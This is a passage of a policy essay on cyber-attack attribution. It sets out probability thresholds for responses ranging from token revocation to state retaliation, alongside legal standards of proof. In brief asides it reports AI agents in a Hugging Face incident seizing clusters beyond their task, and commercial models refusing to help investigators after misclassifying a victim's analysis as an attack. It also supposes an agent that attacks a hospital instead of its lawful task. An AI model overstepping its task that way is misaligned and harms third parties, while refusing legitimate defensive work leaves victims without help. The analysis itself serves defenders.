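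A correct finding might also change nothing, because some attackers, as Davis and colleagues acknowledge, do not care about exposure. An accused government could dismiss the organisation as a tool of its member companies, particularly if most came from one country. Microsoft, which sponsored the study, sells software that attackers exploit and would have an interest in some of the organisation's findings. Davis and colleagues call their study preliminary and only touch on funding, although whoever funds the organisation could affect its independence and reputation.

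A further objection, based on Egloff and Smeets' argument, is that an independent body would publish when its investigation was finished, even if a government was still watching the intruder or negotiating with the state behind it. The body could agree to wait when asked, but that would let governments influence what the public learns, which the body was supposed to avoid.

For AI incidents, the missing evidence would more often be in a company's logs than in an intelligence agency's files. Outsiders who see those logs can disagree with the developer, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI about the motive for the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had arranged their review. Without a legal right to see such records, an attribution body could investigate only the developers that agreed to cooperate.

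## How much evidence should each response require?

Defenders seldom see every log relevant to an attack, so they have to act on incomplete evidence. Containment depends on evidence that the activity is malicious, while punishment also depends on evidence that a particular party is responsible, though people often merge these two claims.

In the Rotterdam example, suppose the parcel company's staff are 90% sure that the copying of customer records is an attack, and 60% sure that, if it is, the marketing agency in Toronto is responsible. They are then only 54% sure that the agency is responsible for an attack (0.9 × 0.6). The decision to cancel the clerk's password depends on the 90%, while a lawsuit against the agency would depend on the 54%.

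Defenders can also know who is behind an activity and still misjudge whether it is malicious. A company may mistake its own hired security testers for intruders. Similarly, the commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face's investigators did so because their safeguards classified a victim's analysis as an attack.

### Deriving a threshold

Let p be the probability that the relevant claim is true. If it is true, the response averts an amount of harm B. If it is false, the response does an amount of harm C for nothing. On average, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C, which is more than zero when:

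p > C ÷ (B + C)

Only the ratio between B and C matters, so they can be in any unit. The table uses invented figures, with B = 50 throughout.

| Response | Claim that has to be true | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a token | Somebody has stolen the token | 1 | 1 ÷ 51, or 2% |
| Suspend a customer's workload | The workload is taking part in an attack | 20 | 20 ÷ 70, or 29% |
| Retaliate against a state | The state is responsible for the attack | 1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 1,050, or 95% |

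Defenders who are 30% sure of each claim should revoke the token. They have barely enough evidence to suspend the workload and far too little to retaliate. The deterrence model's rule for when to punish is the same calculation in different notation.

In practice B would vary as well, and defenders should subtract from it any harm the response does even when the suspicion is right. For example, if an attacker is using a hospital's server, switching it off harms the hospital.

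The threshold is only a break-even point. A government that retaliated twenty times, and was 95% sure each time, would on average hit the wrong state once. That mistake would do 1,000 units of harm, slightly more than the 950 that the other nineteen strikes would avert.

### Waiting, and steps that can be undone

The formula assumes that defenders must act now or never, but they can usually investigate first. Suppose an investigation would settle the matter, and the attacker would do an amount of harm D in the meantime. Waiting costs D if the suspicion is right, and acting at once costs C if it is wrong. Acting at once is therefore better when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

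p > C ÷ (C + D)

D cannot be larger than B, so the chance to investigate never lowers the threshold. If waiting would allow little extra damage, defenders should be much surer before they act. If the attacker would do all the damage during the wait, the threshold is the same as it would be without the chance to investigate.

A response that defenders can undo has a smaller C. Suppose a cloud company pauses a workload for an hour while a technician checks it, and restores it at once if it is innocent. The customer loses 2 instead of 20.

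| Response | C | Now or never | Waiting costs 5 | Waiting costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a token | 1 | 2% | 17% | 3% |
| Pause a workload for an hour and check it | 2 | 4% | 29% | 6% |
| Suspend a workload with no quick way back | 20 | 29% | 80% | 40% |
| Retaliate against a state | 1,000 | 95% | 99.5% | 97% |

A company that is 35% sure a workload is the culprit, and would lose 5 by waiting, should pause the workload but not suspend it indefinitely. At Hugging Face, the agents gained control of several clusters in under 13 hours. Waiting would have been damaging, so Hugging Face had good reason to cut off access on fairly weak evidence.

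Real investigations often end in doubt, which makes waiting less useful and puts the correct threshold somewhere between the "now or never" figure and the figures to its right. Pausing a workload does little harm only if somebody then checks and restores it. Even then, some harm is permanent, such as when a hospital has to postpone an operation until it is too late.

Delay can weaken retaliation too. Hill (2019), in *The Ultimate Challenge*, a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, asks how long a state would need to raise its confidence from low to high, and warns that a badly timed response may fail to influence the attacker. Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, include a short gap between attack and attribution among the factors that help an accusation succeed. Neither work quantifies the harm from delay.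 In the table, retaliation requires at least 97% certainty even when the harm from waiting is 30, because the harm from hitting the wrong state is much larger.

Derian-Toth and colleagues point out that investigating also costs money and takes up staff who could be defending the network. If defenders are already 20% sure that somebody has stolen a token, and the threshold for revoking it is at most 17%, they gain nothing by first investigating until they are 90% sure.

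### Legal standards of proof

Lawyers have scales of their own. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a study by European and Chinese teams for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes four standards of proof:

- Prima facie evidence is enough to support a claim unless somebody rebuts it.
- A preponderance of evidence outweighs the evidence on the other side.
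- Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no room for rational doubt.

In Derian-Toth and colleagues' illustrative thresholds, an economic sanction might require a preponderance of evidence (51%), and military force might require proof beyond reasonable doubt (99.9%).

At the threshold, C ÷ B equals p ÷ (1 − p), so each percentage implies a ratio between the harm of a mistaken response and the benefit of a correct one. A 51% standard makes sense if sanctioning the wrong party does about as much harm as sanctioning the right one prevents, which could be true of a sanction on one hacker's bank account. For a large AI developer with millions of customers, a mistake might do four times as much harm as a correct sanction prevents, which would raise the threshold to 80%. The 99.9% standard implies that a mistaken use of force is 999 times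 as bad as failing to use force when it is justified.

According to GCSP, the prevailing view is that the required proof should rise with the severity of the response, which agrees with the formula. Hill quotes a different principle, that the required confidence rises with the gravity of the attack. But a worse attack increases B, which lowers the threshold if the response stays the same. If B rises from 50 to 500, the threshold for suspending a workload drops from 29% to 4%. The principle Hill quotes works for retaliation because a worse attack permits a harsher reply, which could be devastating to a wrongly accused state. It would be a mistake to apply it to containment and require more proof to disconnect a machine when the attack looks catastrophic.

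None of these standards suits a threshold as low as 2%. They were developed for disputes between parties, but a company that cancels its own token doesn't have to prove anything to anyone.

### Confidence is different from probability

Intelligence analysts often state how confident they are in a judgement. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts a scale published by the US intelligence community, applies "high confidence" to judgements that rest on good, consistent reporting from several sources, with few gaps or assumptions and little risk of deception. This rating describes the quality of the evidence and is separate from the probability that the claim is true.

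Public statements mix probabilities with descriptions of the evidence. Derian-Toth and colleagues note that the CIA had "high confidence" that Russian military intelligence created NotPetya, while Britain called the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible. The British phrase expresses a probability, and the American one mainly describes the evidence. The two governments may have meant much the same thing, but a reader cannot put both phrases into the formula.

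Decision-makers need to know both the probability that a suspect is responsible and the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. Suppose two teams each report a 60% chance that a developer's agents carried out an attack. One team has spent a month on the case and has run out of leads. The other has read a single log file and expects more logs tomorrow. Waiting a day makes far more sense for the second team. The quality of the evidence therefore mostly affects whether to wait, and the probability determines whether to act once waiting is over.

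### Countermeasures and self-defence

Since self-defence can involve military force and countermeasures cannot, the formula would normally require more evidence for self-defence, but the law comes close to doing the opposite. ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* presents a paper by Jeremy Davis, who argues that international law allows no mistakes about who deserves a countermeasure, which in effect demands proof beyond reasonable doubt. A state acting in self-defence only has to be reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. Davis would require a preponderance of evidence for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for self-defence.

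*Attribution*, a guide from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), describes a similar tension. A state considering a response should judge the evidence as a reasonable state would, but if it takes countermeasures against the wrong state, it breaks the law even if its judgement was reasonable.

These rules may conflict less than Davis suggests. The reasonableness rule sets how sure a state must be before it acts, while the rule about mistakes sets who is responsible for them afterwards. Finland's published position, for instance, is that a state must make full reparation for damage from a wrongful act. A government that expects to make reparation for its mistakes has a reason to include C in its calculation, whatever percentage it uses. It is harder to see why a mistaken use of force should be easier to excuse.

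GCSP's two teams disagree about whether any fixed standard applies outside a court. The European team thinks international law sets none, and that a state acting alone risks breaking the law if it is wrong. The Chinese team thinks the evidence should reach some threshold before a state takes countermeasures or acts in self-defence, though it is unsure whether anyone can define that threshold.

The government positions that CCDCOE has collected do not settle how much evidence is required, and none of the five described here gives a number. The United States said in 2016 that the law cannot require absolute certainty and generally requires states to act reasonably. Germany and Italy want a "sufficient level of confidence". The Netherlands would vary the burden of proof with the seriousness of the violation and the intended countermeasure. Brazil warns against lowering the standard just because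 cyberattacks are hard to trace.

Governments also disagree about whether they must publish their evidence. Many hold that the law does not require it, while Russia says that nobody should publicly blame a state without technical evidence. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) proposes a legal duty to publish enough for others to check an accusation, and criticises the United States, France, the Netherlands and Britain for blocking evidentiary standards. A government can easily claim to have met a threshold if nobody else can examine its evidence.

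In data that Derian-Toth and colleagues compiled on state-sponsored operations up to March 2020, 65% of public attributions came only from private parties. Evidence standards for countermeasures would not bind a security firm or a newspaper, but its accusation could push a government to respond.

### Certainty about the facts may not be enough

A government may know exactly what happened and still lack a legal basis for blaming another state. GCSP explains that funding hackers, sheltering them or tolerating their work does not by itself make a state responsible for their actions. On the majority view, the state must have controlled the particular operation from start to finish and been able to stop it.

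A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their orders. But when a private group goes beyond a state's instructions, those instructions do not make the state responsible for the group's conduct. Suppose a government gives an AI agent a lawful task and the agent attacks a foreign hospital instead. The government might be responsible if an intelligence agency was running the agent, but might not be if a contractor was. This is an inference about how the rules might apply, since they predate AI agents.

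Gathering more evidence can also be unlawful. Investigators sometimes break into computers in the suspected country, which may violate its sovereignty. GCSP's Chinese team argues that governments should not base public accusations on evidence they obtained illegally. Its European team would let a government use such evidence if the accusation is correct, but would still hold it responsible for the break-in. A defender who needs 95% certainty is more tempted to take that risk than one who needs 2%.

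### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Nobody can measure the probability that a new AI agent has stolen a particular token, so critics can fairly say that the formula makes a guess look scientific.

For many responses, a rough guess is enough. Three analysts who put the chance of theft at 5%, 30% and 80% should all revoke the token if they must do it now or never. With the same estimates, they would disagree about suspending a workload, but they could pause it while they look for better evidence.

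The objection is much stronger for retaliation. People cannot reliably tell a 94% chance from a 96% chance, and C, the harm from hitting the wrong state, is also uncertain. If that harm is 100 units, the threshold is 67%. If hitting the wrong state starts a war and the harm is 10,000 units, the threshold is 99.5%. A government could pick whichever figure justified what it already wanted to do.

It can make this harder by asking a separate team to argue for other suspects and by requiring evidence from independent sources. The formula is still useful because using it requires officials to state how much harm they expect from a mistake. For less disruptive and more frequent responses, defenders can test their guesses by checking whether about 30% of the workloads they rated 30% likely to be attacking turned out to be.

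### Small harms add up

A security team may face thousands of weak suspicions. Suppose it revokes 1,000 tokens, each with a 3% chance of being stolen. If revoking a stolen token averts 50 units of harm and revoking a legitimate one causes 1 unit, the team averts 1,500 units on average (30 × 50) and causes 970 (970 × 1). The revocations are then worthwhile as a group, provided the harms simply add up.

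The harms and benefits of revoking tokens often don't grow in proportion to the number revoked. If all 1,000 tokens are revoked and the staff can replace only 100 a day, the other 900 users have to wait, and each unnecessary revocation may do 3 units of harm instead of 1. The threshold for revocation then rises to about 6%, and revoking all the tokens does more harm than good. The benefits may also overlap, because ten stolen tokens that open the same database do not allow ten times the damage of one.

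Defenders therefore need to count the total harm as well as the harm from each decision. Salesloft's mass revocation interrupted a service for 18 days, which is much worse than the inconvenience of replacing one token. A company can limit automatic revocations and require a manager's approval beyond that limit. The low threshold then still applies on ordinary days, but someone has to reconsider C when the number of revocations grows.

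### Attackers can cause false alarms

Attackers can also exploit a low threshold. If the parcel company locks an account after five wrong passwords, an AI agent could stop the whole company from working by entering wrong passwords for every employee, without breaking into anything.

An attacker can also weaken the evidence. Suppose one in ten workloads that a cloud company examines is attacking, and a traffic pattern appears in 90% of attacking workloads and 1% of innocent ones. Seeing the pattern raises the probability that a workload is attacking from 10% to 91%. If an attacker learns to make the pattern appear in 30% of innocent workloads, seeing it raises the probability only to 25%. That is below the 29% threshold for suspending a workload, but still high enough to justify a short pause if waiting would cause a loss of 30.

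Unless the parcel company notices that somebody is forging the pattern, it will keep assuming 91%. It can reduce the risk by looking for evidence that is harder to fake and by choosing responses that an attacker gains little from provoking. For instance, it could slow down repeated logins or ask for a second proof of identity instead of locking accounts.

False evidence about states is more dangerous. Derian-Toth and colleagues think operations that frame another country are rare, but concede that nobody knows how many have succeeded. A 95% estimate that a particular state is responsible should account for the possibility of undetected framing, which may lower it below 95%.

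### Low thresholds can become routine

If staff pause workloads on a 4% suspicion, up to 96 of every 100 pauses will be unnecessary. Staff may stop checking carefully, or get so used to pausing customers' workloads that they leave them off for days on the same weak evidence. They would then be applying a threshold that made sense for a one-hour pause to a much more harmful response.

Expiry dates help match the length of a pause to the evidence for it. If an hour's pause does 2 units of harm to an innocent customer, a day's pause at the same rate does 48, and the threshold for pausing rises from 4% to 49%. When a pause ends unless somebody renews it, the staff must find better evidence or let the customer resume. Similarly, a draft commentary from the United Nations International Law Commission describes countermeasures as temporary steps that lose their justification once they have achieved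 their purpose.

An attacker might wait for a pause to expire, so somebody should check the workload before it restarts. Some responses should not expire. A revoked token, for example, should stay revoked, because a thief may still have it and the rightful user can get a new one.

Reviewing past responses can show whether the evidence threshold is set well. Suppose a cloud company suspended 100 workloads and later found that only 10 had been attacking. If stopping an attacker averts 50 units of harm and suspending an innocent workload causes 20, the company averted 500 units and caused 1,800, so it should require more evidence. If 40 had been attacking, it would have averted 2,000 and caused 1,200. The reviewers should not be the people who ordered the suspensions. They also need to examine some workloads that the company left alone, because reviewing only the suspensions would reveal false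 alarms but not missed attacks.

Compensation can correct defenders' incentives when their mistakes harm other people. If the cloud company bears only 2 of the 20 units of harm from a wrongful suspension, it benefits from suspending at 4% confidence, although 29% would be best for everyone together. Having to compensate innocent customers would correct that. But if the company pays the whole 20 and the attack would harm only strangers, it may decide never to suspend anyone. A public fund could pay the innocent customers instead, or the law could also make the company liable for attacks it had good reason to stop. Neither arrangement works well for retaliation, since money cannot bring back people killed by a mistaken strike.
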